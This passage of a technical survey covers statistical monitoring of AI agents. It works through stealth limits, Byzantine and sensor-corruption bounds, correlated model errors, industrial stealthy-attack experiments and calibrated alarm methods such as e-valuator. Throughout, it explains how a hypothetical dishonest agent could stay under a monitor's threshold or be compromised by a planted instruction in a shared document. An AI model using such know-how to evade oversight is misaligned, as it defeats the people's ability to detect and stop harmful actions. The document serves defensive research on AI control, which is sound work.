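No specification gives the probability that an honest agent will run a given command at a given point in a job. The company can estimate frequencies from past runs, but next week's assignment will be different. The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible outputs could serve as a reference policy, unless training gave the model a hidden aim, in which case they already reflect that aim. A second, trusted model could supply the reference instead, but then ordinary differences between the two models would count as evidence of misbehaviour.

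An agent's actions are text, and a long command with its file names and dates may never have occurred before in exactly that form. Much honest work therefore involves commands that no honest agent has run before, so a command's novelty doesn't prove dishonesty. If a model samples from its full range of outputs, no command is strict proof of dishonesty, because an honest model would give every possible command some positive probability. The company has to group commands into types before it can count anything, and absolute continuity then depends on how finely it groups them.

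The covert-communication theorems also assume that, when nobody is sending, each observation is independent of the others, but an agent's actions come in related groups. If honest permission changes arrived in batches of ten, the weekly average would still be 12.5, but the standard deviation would be about 11 instead of 3.5. A dishonest agent could then hide roughly three times as many extra changes from a monitor that only counts them. A monitor that accounted for the batches could use them to detect the agent, since a single change on its own would look odd. KL divergence can handle such patterns, but calculating it requires the honest probability of each action given everything before it.

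### Statistical and semantic indistinguishability

The same command can be legitimate or harmful depending on its purpose. For example, a payments agent might copy last night's backup to a storage bucket called "backups-eu-2". This is its assigned job if the company owns the bucket, but theft if an outsider does.

If the monitor receives only the command and its output, and both are identical in the two cases, then the cases are statistically indistinguishable. V is zero, and neither a more capable monitor nor more data of the same kind would help. To tell the cases apart, the company has to record something else, such as which account owns the bucket.

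Now suppose the log does contain the owner's account number, but the monitor doesn't identify it as an outsider's and scores both runs 2 out of 10. The KL divergence is then zero for the scores but large, or even infinite, for the logs. This is semantic indistinguishability, where the log contains the evidence but the monitor fails to interpret it correctly. A monitor with a list of the company's accounts would catch the theft.

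The theorems in this area apply only to the data the detector receives. Because processing can't increase KL divergence, a proof that no detector could succeed with the full log also covers every monitor that reads that log. But a test in which a monitor gives honest and dishonest runs the same scores shows only that this monitor didn't distinguish them. An engineer could still expose an agent that relied on such a test, for example by looking up an account number.

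## Limits on the number of compromised parts when all agents share one model

A company that can't tell whether one agent is honest might run several and compare their reports. Control theory and distributed computing both have guarantees for this arrangement. The guarantees hold however the compromised parts behave, so they need no stealth budget, but they do require bounded compromise, a limit on how many parts the attacker controls.

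### Recovering the state from partly false readings

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies a noiseless linear plant with p sensors. An attacker controls up to q of them and can replace their readings with any numbers. The operator doesn't know which sensors are corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same while the operator collects readings, which they consider realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state.

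The operator can recover the state only if q, the maximum number of corrupted sensors, is less than half of p, the total number of sensors. Suppose four thermometers measure the same tank and an attacker can corrupt up to two. If two read 80 degrees and two read 95, the operator cannot tell which pair is corrupted. A fifth thermometer reading 80 would show that the tank is at 80, because a temperature of 95 would require three corrupted thermometers. The general proof uses the same argument. Recovery fails exactly when two different states could each have produced all the readings with at most q sensors corrupted.

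When sensors measure different things, the operator may be unable to recover the state even if fewer than half of them are corrupted. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that the operator can recover the state despite up to q corrupted sensors if and only if the readings still determine it after any 2q sensors are removed. If two states each fit the readings from all but at most q sensors, then both fit the readings from all but at most 2q. If those remaining readings determine the state, the two states are the same.

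The three-meter power grid described earlier fails this test with even one corrupted meter. If the meters read 13 and 6 for the two angles and 4 for their difference, the true angles could be 10 and 6 (first reading false), 13 and 9 (second reading false) or 13 and 6 (third reading false). The operator knows that a reading is false but not which one.

Readings over several steps give the operator more information than readings from one step. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear plants tolerate the largest possible number of corrupted sensors, which is three for a plant with seven.

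### Agreement without a trusted centre

In the sensor problem, one honest operator receives every reading. Agents that must decide among themselves have no such operator, and a compromised agent can send different messages to different members of the group. Reaching agreement despite this is called the Byzantine agreement problem. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, give short proofs that, without digital signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f compromised ones, so a group of seven can tolerate at most two.

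The smallest case has three agents, A, B and C, who must decide whether to keep or delete a database. Honest agents must all reach the same decision, and if they all start with the same preference, they must choose it. Suppose some set of programs achieves this even when one agent is compromised. Take two copies of each program and connect them in a ring of six:

A(keep) – B(keep) – C(keep) – A(delete) – B(delete) – C(delete) – back to the start

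Any two neighbours in this ring receive the same messages as two honest agents whose compromised third member is imitating the other four programs. The rules for honest agents therefore apply to every neighbouring pair:

- B(keep) and C(keep) both prefer to keep the database, so they choose "keep".
- A(delete) and B(delete) both prefer to delete it, so they choose "delete".
- C(keep) and A(delete) are also neighbours, so they must make the same choice, but they have already made different ones.

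The contradiction means that no such programs exist. The same argument applies to a larger group of up to 3f agents if they are divided into three blocks of at most f. It fails when messages are signed, because a compromised agent can no longer forge the others' messages.

### Seven agents and one common cause

Both theorems take the limit on compromised parts as given and don't calculate the chance of exceeding it. Suppose the payments company runs seven agents on the same job and acts on the majority's report. Each agent has a 10% chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, the chance of four or more is

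35(0.1)⁴(0.9)³ + 21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.27%

If a single cause compromises either all seven or none, the chance is 10%, the same as for one agent.

For a case in between, we can use the correlation of 0.39 that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports between the errors of different language models. The correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority fails. If a common cause makes all seven agents fail or succeed together in 39% of jobs, and they fail independently in the rest, the majority fails 4.1% of the time. If instead the risk varies between jobs according to a beta distribution, and the agents fail independently given a job's risk, the majority fails 7.1% of the time.

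| Relation between compromises | Four or more of seven (majority fails) | Three or more of seven (Byzantine limit exceeded) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| Correlation 0.39, occasional common cause | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Correlation 0.39, risk varies by job | 7.1% | 11% |
| One common cause | 10% | 10% |

With an occasional common cause, the failure rate never falls below 3.9%, no matter how many agents are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for models whose errors depend partly on a shared random factor. If each model errs 10% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half the variation, the paper's formula gives an error rate of 3.5% for a majority vote of infinitely many models.

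The theorems still hold for seven copies of one model. But if a flaw in the model can compromise every copy, the only safe assumption is that all seven may be compromised, and neither theorem guarantees any protection in that case.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, when they proposed running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

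Individually, 23 of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Some students made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults they examined.

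Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

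Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times, so correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit.

### Correlated errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In the larger dataset, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, as did sharing an underlying architecture, so most of the agreement above chance remained between models that shared neither.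 More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the agent may therefore overlook the agent's mistakes.

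Kohli measured how many independent votes a group of models is worth. With N models and an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Nine models from seven families judged the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority of nine independent models of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if they were independent.

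Models also tend to make the same mistakes on a specialised task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer.

These experiments measure mistakes on questions and programs with known answers, and none includes a model with a harmful aim. Two models that fail the same legal question might respond differently to a planted instruction. The correlation of 0.39 is therefore reasonable to use in an example, but it is not an estimate of how often agents would be compromised together.

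### Shared training, shared input and communication

Compromises can be correlated for different reasons, and each reason needs a different defence. If a harmful aim comes from training, every copy of the model has it. Using models from different developers reduces this risk, though the error studies suggest that models trained on similar material will still share some flaws.

A shared input can compromise agents that have nothing else in common. If all seven payments agents read a document containing an instruction to copy the customer table, every agent that obeys such instructions is compromised at once. The ambiguous specification in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had a comparable effect, because it stayed the same when the model or programming language changed. The payments company could reduce this risk by giving some agents a different source of information. For example, one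 agent could look up a storage bucket's owner in the cloud provider's records while the others rely on the project's documents.

Communication between agents can be worse than a single common cause. If each of seven agents has an independent 10% chance of being compromised at the start, there is a 52% chance that at least one is. If that agent can persuade three others to join it, the majority can fail about half the time. Communication also breaks the assumption that the set of corrupted parts stays fixed, since a message can reach every agent in seconds. The company can limit the damage by making the agents submit their reports before they read one another's messages. But the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment were told not to confer, and their programs still failed together, so isolation removes only this one cause of joint failure.

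### Copies that behave differently

Two agents with the same weights don't necessarily act alike, because their behaviour also depends on what they read and the work they are given. If only one of seven copies reads the document with the planted instruction, that document directly compromises at most one, and a majority vote still works. Knight and Leveson's programs are a mild example of the same fault having different effects. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, though the first program also failed every time the second did.

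Random variation is a weaker source of difference. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a model's prompts or randomness setting did not eliminate the similarity among its outputs. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, as the number of samples from one model grows, their vote settles on the model's most common answer. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces those the model usually makes. It works best when wrong answers are scattered, but agents following the same planted instruction would probably give the same wrong answer.

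### Pooling evidence from several copies

A shared model also helps the defender, because misbehaviour by one copy is evidence about the others. In the example with a correlation of 0.39, learning that one agent is compromised raises the probability for each of the others from 10% to 45%. If the agents were independent, that probability would stay at 10%. If the company finds that one copy tried to steal data without any outside instruction, it has good reason to suspend them all.

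The company can also pool weak evidence from all copies in a single CUSUM. Suppose every copy has the same hidden aim and changes permissions in 1 of 50 actions, while an honest copy does so in 1 of 200. If the company allows one false alarm a week, the rule log γ / D gives a detection delay of about 610 actions for a single copy, which is more than a working day. Pooling seven copies cuts the delay to about 110 actions from each, less than two hours' work, and pooling 100 copies cuts it to about 10 from each. These figures include the higher threshold that pooled alarms need because more actions create more chances for a false alarm.

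Pooling also reduces the number of covert steps each copy can hide under the square-root law. In the earlier example, one agent could hide 7.5 covert steps in 10,000 actions, but each of a hundred copies could hide only 0.75. This limit applies when the company compares all the actions with one accurate benign baseline and the copies cannot offset their covert steps with harmless ones.

But pooling evidence can hide a single compromised agent. If only one of the seven copies changes permissions too often, the six uncompromised copies lower the total by more than that one raises it. In an alarm designed to catch seven compromised copies, the total then drifts towards zero, and the alarm may never detect the one. The company needs an alarm for each agent as well as the pooled one. It should also group agents by what they have read, because an instruction planted in a document may have compromised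 any agent that read it, whichever model the agent runs on.

### What different models add

Using several models protects against faults they don't share. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that committees of models have made automated judges more resistant to planted instructions. Ron and colleagues' groups of three programs also failed about a third as often as single programs. A few models provide most of the benefit. The first five of Kohli's judges were worth 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22.

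A company can't easily prove that its models are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independent failure when the required reliability is extremely high. If seven agents were each compromised in 1% of jobs, and independently, a majority would be compromised in about one job in 3 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take almost 9 million jobs without a compromised majority. Using models from different companies is also poor evidence of independence. Kim and colleagues found two such models that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

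For an irreversible action, the company could hold the action if any model objects, instead of taking a majority vote. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was wrong on 28% of the sentence pairs, but all nine models were wrong on only 5.1%. This rule would cause many more false alarms, because at least one model was wrong on 71% of the pairs. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so ordinary commands might cause fewer objections. Even so, the rule is practical only for rare actions, such as starting the job that copies the customer table.

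## What industrial testbeds showed about undetected attacks

The theorems assume that the plant follows its equations exactly. Engineers have also tried stealthy attacks on simulated and real plants, where the detector's model is only approximate. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues attacked a simplified simulation of the Tennessee-Eastman process, a chemical reactor that researchers often use to test control methods.

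### A reactor that takes hours to become dangerous

Inside the reactor, two gases combine to form a liquid. The pressure is normally 2,700 kPa, and above 3,000 kPa the vessel could explode. Venting gas lowers the pressure but wastes raw material, so the reactor is cheapest to run close to the limit.

Cárdenas and colleagues falsified one sensor at a time, with no detector in place. Only false pressure readings made the reactor unsafe. When they set the pressure reading to its lowest possible value, the controller reduced venting, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kPa after almost 20 hours.

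They then added a CUSUM for each of three sensors. The score is the absolute difference between the sensor reading and the value predicted by a linear model of the reactor. To set the allowance k, they simulated 10,000 normal runs of 40 hours each and chose a value just above the average score. For the pressure sensor, k is 4.1 kPa and the threshold h is 10,000. This high threshold delays the alarm, but the delay was acceptable because the reactor needs at least 10 hours to become unsafe.

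The attacker knows the model, k, h and the control signals. It tries to raise the pressure for 20 hours without triggering the alarm, in one of three ways:

- In a surge attack, it reports the lowest possible pressure until G is about to reach h, and then makes only the small errors that hold G there.
- In a bias attack, it adds the same error at every step. To stay hidden for n steps, it can add at most h/n + k. This is 54 kPa over 200 steps and 9.1 kPa over 2,000.
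- In a geometric attack, the error starts small and grows by a fixed percentage. If it grew by about 2% per step for 200 steps, it could rise from 4 kPa to about 220 kPa before G reached h.

Surge attacks did little damage because of the reactor's inertia. When G reached the threshold, the pressure had barely begun to respond, and the small errors allowed after that had no further effect. Geometric attacks were the most successful because they introduce the largest errors after the reactor has drifted. Cárdenas and colleagues ran each attack 20 times, with the attacker controlling either the pressure sensor or all three sensors. They concluded that the detector missed the stealthy attacks but the plant stayed safe.

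Inertia also leaves time to act after an alarm. In one test, the attacker halved the pressure readings. Without a detector, the reactor became unsafe at hour 23.2. The CUSUM raised its alarm at hour 10.7, and the control system replaced the false readings with the model's predictions, which kept the pressure safe. To test the effect of responding to false alarms, the researchers cut the thresholds to a tenth and simulated 1,000 runs without attacks. The highest pressure after a false alarm was 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in normal operation.

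### What earlier evaluations had measured

In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, reviewed how researchers had tested detectors that compare a plant with a model of its physics. They distinguish stateless tests, which judge each residual separately, from stateful tests such as the CUSUM, which carry evidence forward. Their table has 45 entries, each covering one or two papers, and its marks add up as follows:

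| Practice | Entries that clearly used it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless test | 28 | 5 |
| Stateful test | 13 | 1 |
| Measured the impact of attacks | 21 | 0 |
| Reported a detection rate | 11 | 0 |
| Reported a false-alarm rate | 9 | 0 |
| Simulation | 32 | 1 |
| Data from an operating plant | 6 | 1 |
| Testbed | 6 | 1 |

Only one entry in the table, a study of electricity meters, is marked for both the impact of attacks and the false-alarm rate. Almost nobody had measured how much harm a detector permits at a given rate of false alarms. The table mistakenly gives neither mark to Cárdenas and colleagues, who examined both. The same nine researchers later published *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018).

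### Measuring attacks that are never detected

Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays below that threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker chooses a gentler attack. The detection rate is therefore always zero, which makes it useless as a metric.

The researchers instead compare detectors on a graph. The horizontal axis is γ, the average time between false alarms in minutes, and the vertical axis is the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time. To plot one point, they choose a threshold, run the plant without attacks and divide the running time by the number of false alarms to get γ. They then find the most damaging attack that stays below the threshold. The better of two detectors allows less deviation at the same γ.

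The graph shows why it helps for a detector to have memory. Suppose the detector predicts each reading from the previous one, so the attacker's false changes add up. A stateless test with a threshold of 5 lets the attacker add almost 5 units at every step, or almost 500 over 100 steps. A CUSUM test with k = 1 and h = 10 allows one jump of 11 and then 1 unit per step, for a total of 110 over the same 100 steps.

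### Results from a water treatment plant

The main testbed was a room-sized water treatment plant with six stages. One stage adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. In the simple attacks the researchers tried first, the stateless and stateful tests both detected false pH readings, but only the stateful test detected a pump that kept running after the controller sent a stop command. The stateful test also easily detected several random attacks, so an ordinary evaluation would have given it a perfect score.

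An attacker who knew how the detector worked did much better. Against a linear model, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than 3 minutes without an alarm. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than 5 minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. The detectors in this comparison would also have raised about 30 or more false alarms an hour.

The results were better for a water tank, whose level follows a simple equation for water flowing in and out. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reads 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. An attacker who makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one therefore needs a gap of 0.3 metres between the two levels to cause a spill. The team ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With a stateless test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that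 false alarms were frequent. A CUSUM test with a false-alarm interval of 170 minutes prevented any spill.

At that interval, one tank would have roughly eight false alarms a day. The estimate is imprecise because the team ran the plant without attacks for only 8 hours, long enough for about three false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, the true interval could plausibly be from 55 minutes to 13 hours.

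### Field data and a simulated grid

Urbina and colleagues also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers. The CUSUM again restricted the attacker more than the stateless test. Predicting one signal from another closely correlated with it restricted the attacker further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. Of the signals, 91.5% were constant, 5.3% were discrete and 3.2% were continuous. The team built prediction models only for the continuous signals, so the experiment left out the discrete ones, which most resemble an AI agent's actions.

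Switching the testbed's pumps on and off rapidly would have damaged them, so stealthy attacks were simulated on a power grid instead. The grid should stay at 60 Hz, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can ruin equipment. The attacker changed the commands that reached the actuators, while the detector received the original commands and accurate sensor readings. A detection model that used both commands and readings limited the deviation to about a tenth of what was possible with a model that used only past readings. The CUSUM test, which accumulates prediction errors over time, outperformed the stateless test, which checks each error separately, except when false alarms came every couple of seconds.

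Attacks on sensors were easier to hide than attacks on actuators. A sensor attacker chooses what the detector reads, so they can be sure of staying below its threshold. An actuator attacker has to predict how the grid will respond, and changes in electricity demand can make that prediction wrong. The simulated attacker knew future demand perfectly, so a real attacker would have to be more cautious.

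The attack's effect also depended on the controller. With a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz indefinitely. Adding an integral term, which responds to the sum of past errors, brought the frequency back to normal, though the attacker could still cause a large deviation for a short time. The integral term gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings, because the controller was then correcting the false reading instead of the actual frequency.

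An AI agent whose monitor has an accurate record of results is like the actuator attacker. But the agent can often predict exactly what a shell command will do, so it faces less uncertainty than someone attacking a grid. The payments company could imitate the integral controller with a program that restores the approved permissions every hour. This would stop the agent from keeping access to the customer table, but the agent could copy the table before the next reset.

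### Assumptions that plants had already strained

The detectors in these experiments didn't depend on Gaussian noise. Cárdenas and colleagues assumed only that the score minus k averages below zero in normal operation and above zero during an attack. Because an attacker can choose any sequence of readings, they had no likelihood ratio, and the exact relation between detection delay and KL divergence doesn't apply to their CUSUM. Both teams set or assessed their thresholds by counting false alarms.

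The assumption of fixed operating conditions also held only approximately. The reactor's linear model was accurate only near its usual pressure and flow. In the water plant, the pH swung widely even in normal operation because acid takes time to act, and a linear model gave poor protection. Control engineers dealt with these problems by measuring the plant and fitting a better model. The reactor's safety depended more on its slow response than on any theorem about noise.

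### What a plant provides that an agent does not

Engineers can re-identify a plant, meaning refit its model from new data, and the same equation will still describe the valve and tank next week. Cárdenas and colleagues' 10,000 normal runs amount to about 45 years of operation. The payments company could also run its agent thousands of times on a copy of its systems, but those runs would show how the agent behaves on the backup job, not on its next task.

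Inertia limits how fast a plant's state can change. The reactor's pressure took many hours to become dangerous even under the strongest attacks. By contrast, the payments agent could send a million customer records of 1 kilobyte each over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in about 80 seconds. Capping its account at 1,000 records a day, as before, would slow it down, but unlike a reactor's inertia, which no command can remove, the cap works only if the agent cannot change it.

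Engineers can also measure how far a plant is from danger, which was 300 kPa in the reactor and 0.3 metres in the tank. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a safety check that predicts the plant's next state and raises an alarm if that state would break a limit such as a maximum pressure. For the payments agent, the company could count the steps remaining before a theft, such as gaining access to the table and to an outside destination. But the count is reliable only if the company knows every route to a theft. If a forgotten account already has access to both, the agent is one command away from the theft.

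### Rebuilding the metric for agents

The horizontal axis applies to agents almost unchanged. The payments company can let the agent do honest work and count the alarms, although it needs far more than three alarms. At one false alarm per 2,500 actions, it would have to record 50,000 honest actions to observe about 20. If an alarm pauses the agent, the company should also measure the effect of each mistaken pause, as Cárdenas and colleagues did for the reactor. A pause may be harmless during a test but harmful halfway through moving a database.

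For agents, the vertical axis needs a different quantity, because deviation per minute cannot describe the harm from a single transfer. Urbina and colleagues let engineers substitute any measure of harm that suits their system. A better one for agents is the probability of completing a specified harmful task within a fixed number of actions, before an alarm can stop it. If attackers copied the whole customer table in 12 of 200 test runs, that probability would be 6%. Multiplying it by a loss of $5 million would give an expected loss of $300,000 per attempt. The company would need a separate curve for each kind of harm, because a monitor that prevents theft may not prevent deletion.

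Finding the worst attack is the hardest part. For a plant, Urbina and colleagues calculate the largest false reading that stays below the threshold. Nobody has such a formula for an agent, so the company would need a red team, meaning people or models that search for successful attacks. Even the plant calculation may miss the worst attack, because it maximises the deviation at each step. The surge attack did much the same and failed on the reactor, where the slower geometric attack was more effective.

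A red team's results give a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, but the company needs an upper limit. If none of 200 attempts succeeds, similar attempts could still succeed up to about 1.5% of the time, and a strategy the team never tried could do much better. The team also has to repeat its tests for every new threshold, because an attacker who knows the detector would change its plan.

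## Learned suspicion scores in place of model residuals

Every detector in those plant experiments scored the residual, the gap between a sensor reading and a model's prediction. Monitors of AI agents usually get their scores from a language model or a trained classifier. A CUSUM can add up either kind of score, but its guarantees depend on properties of residuals that learned scores lack.

In a linear plant with Gaussian noise, healthy residuals are independent from step to step and follow a distribution that engineers can derive from the plant's equations, so they can calculate a threshold before collecting any data. If they also specify the attack, they can convert each residual into a log-likelihood ratio, the score that makes the CUSUM optimal. When the payments company's monitor gives an action 7 out of 10, the company doesn't know how often honest actions score 7, whether one 7 makes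 another more likely, or how much more common a 7 is during a theft.

### How correlated and coarse scores change the false-alarm rate

Suppose the monitor gives a score of 2 to 90% of honest actions and a score of 6 to the rest. With the settings used before, k = 3 and h = 8, the CUSUM total G falls by 1 after a 2 (but never below zero) and rises by 3 after a 6. If the scores are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every 310 actions.

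But a monitor that rereads the recent history at each step will often keep giving high scores for a while after one odd command. Suppose 6s still make up a tenth of all scores, but a 6 now follows a 6 half the time. Three 6s in a row set off the alarm, and after a first 6 the chance of two more is 25%, instead of 1% when scores are independent. The false-alarm interval therefore drops to about 70 actions. An engineer who checked only the average score or the share of 6s would not see this change.

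The same problem arises when a company tests a monitor on single actions but counts false alarms per job. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest items. If a job contains ten items and the false alarms are independent, the monitor flags 40.1% of honest jobs. If it is unknown how the false alarms depend on one another, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

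Coarse scores cause a different problem. Suppose 1 honest action in 500 scores 8 or more, and 1 in 20,000 scores 9 or more. An alarm on single scores then gives five false alarms a week with a threshold of 8, or one every eight weeks with a threshold of 9. No whole-number threshold gives the one a week that the company wanted.

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't give the false-alarm rate directly. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a score that estimates the chance that a run will succeed. Suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 runs score 0.005, the other 1,000 score 0.5, and both scores are accurate. Then 495 runs in the first group succeed, and 500 in the second. A user who wants false alarms on at most 1% of successful runs might flag every run that scores below 0.01. That rule flags 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half.

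### Ville's inequality and the 1/α threshold

Sadhuka and colleagues' method, e-valuator, takes the scores from any monitor and turns them into a measure of evidence with a known false-alarm limit. Let p_good and p_bad be the probabilities of a sequence of scores among runs that end well and runs that end badly. After t steps, the evidence is

M(t) = p_bad(S₁, …, S_t) / p_good(S₁, …, S_t)

with M(0) = 1. M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at every step that the run is bad. In a good run these bets are fair. Given the scores so far, the next score s has probability p_good(s) and multiplies M by p_bad(s)/p_good(s), so the average multiplier is

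Σ p_good(s) × p_bad(s)/p_good(s) = Σ p_bad(s) = 1

For example, permission changes make up 1 in 200 of the payments agent's actions when it is honest and 1 in 20 when it is dishonest, so a permission change multiplies M by 10 and any other action multiplies it by 0.955. For an honest agent, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 0.955, which is 1.

Suppose the gambler stops when M first reaches 1/α, or at the end of the run if it never does. Stopping early can't change the average outcome of a fair game, so the average final amount over good runs is still $1. Let P be the chance that M reaches 1/α in a good run. The runs that reach 1/α contribute at least P/α to that average, and the other runs can't lower it because M is never negative. Hence P/α ≤ 1, and P ≤ α.

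This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence that obeys this limit an e-process. A company that accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm over a whole run sets the threshold at 100. The proof allows the probabilities of the next score to depend on all the earlier ones, so the scores don't have to be independent.

The logarithm of M is the CUSUM's running total without the reset at zero. Dropping the reset allows a much lower threshold. The threshold for log M is the logarithm of 100, or 4.6, whereas Huang and Veeravalli's rising threshold for a CUSUM reached about 21 after a week with the same 1% limit. But the e-process is slower to detect misbehavior when an agent starts honestly, because log M falls by about 17 on average over one honest day of 500 actions. If the payments agent then begins to change permissions in 1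 of 20 actions, the alarm takes about 310 more actions to go off, compared with 65 if the agent had misbehaved from the start.

### What calibration runs can guarantee

Nobody knows p_good or p_bad for a real monitor, so e-valuator estimates their ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step, it trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores so far whether the run will fail. Bayes' rule converts the prediction into M. If the classifier gives a run an 80% chance of failure and 40% of all runs fail, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6.

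An estimated ratio is not exactly a fair bet, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from a second batch of runs. They record the highest value M reached in each successful run and choose a threshold near the top of those values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of batch, at most a fraction α of future successful runs will cross the threshold, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most α + δ.

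This is weaker than Ville's guarantee because an unlucky batch of calibration runs can produce a bad threshold. Future honest runs also have to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so a threshold fitted to one-day jobs doesn't cover a job that lasts a week, or a month in which honest work changes. Calibration needs at least 59 successful runs when α and δ are both 5%, and 459 when both are 1%. If the payments agent's jobs take a week each, one agent would need almost nine years to complete 459. With too few runs, e-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

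The calibrated guarantee holds for any score, however poor. The likelihood ratio affects only how many bad runs the alarm catches and how soon.

### Testing e-valuator on agents that make mistakes

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on three agents and six sets of maths and general-knowledge questions. For two of the agents, a small language model estimated the chance of success after each tool call. For the third, which reasoned step by step without tools, a model trained to check reasoning supplied the scores. A run counted as bad if it ended in a wrong answer, so all the failures were accidental.

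On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the researchers reported these results for a false-alarm limit of 40%:

| Alarm rule | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, threshold at 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated M with a version of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator (estimated M with a calibrated threshold) | 31% | 78% |

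Because of estimation, the rule in the second row slightly exceeds its limit here, and it also exceeded its limit on three of the other five datasets. E-valuator kept to its limit on all six. On a set of competition maths problems, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator halted failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other rules took at least 6.8.

A limit of 30% or 40% on false alarms makes sense when each one only wastes computing time, but the payments company couldn't interrupt a third of its honest jobs. It would need a much lower limit, at which an alarm catches fewer failures and calibration takes more runs.

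### A single threshold against an e-process

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) asked whether the e-process is worth its added complexity. Their simpler alarm fires the first time the raw safety score drops below a fixed threshold calibrated on past runs. They compared it with two versions of e-valuator on maths problems, using one model that solved 90% of them and another that solved 26%.

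The single threshold caught roughly as many wrong answers as the calibrated version of e-valuator, and it raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. The "anytime" version of e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit on the weaker model when the limit was 5% or 10%, the strict limits that matter most for an agent in production.

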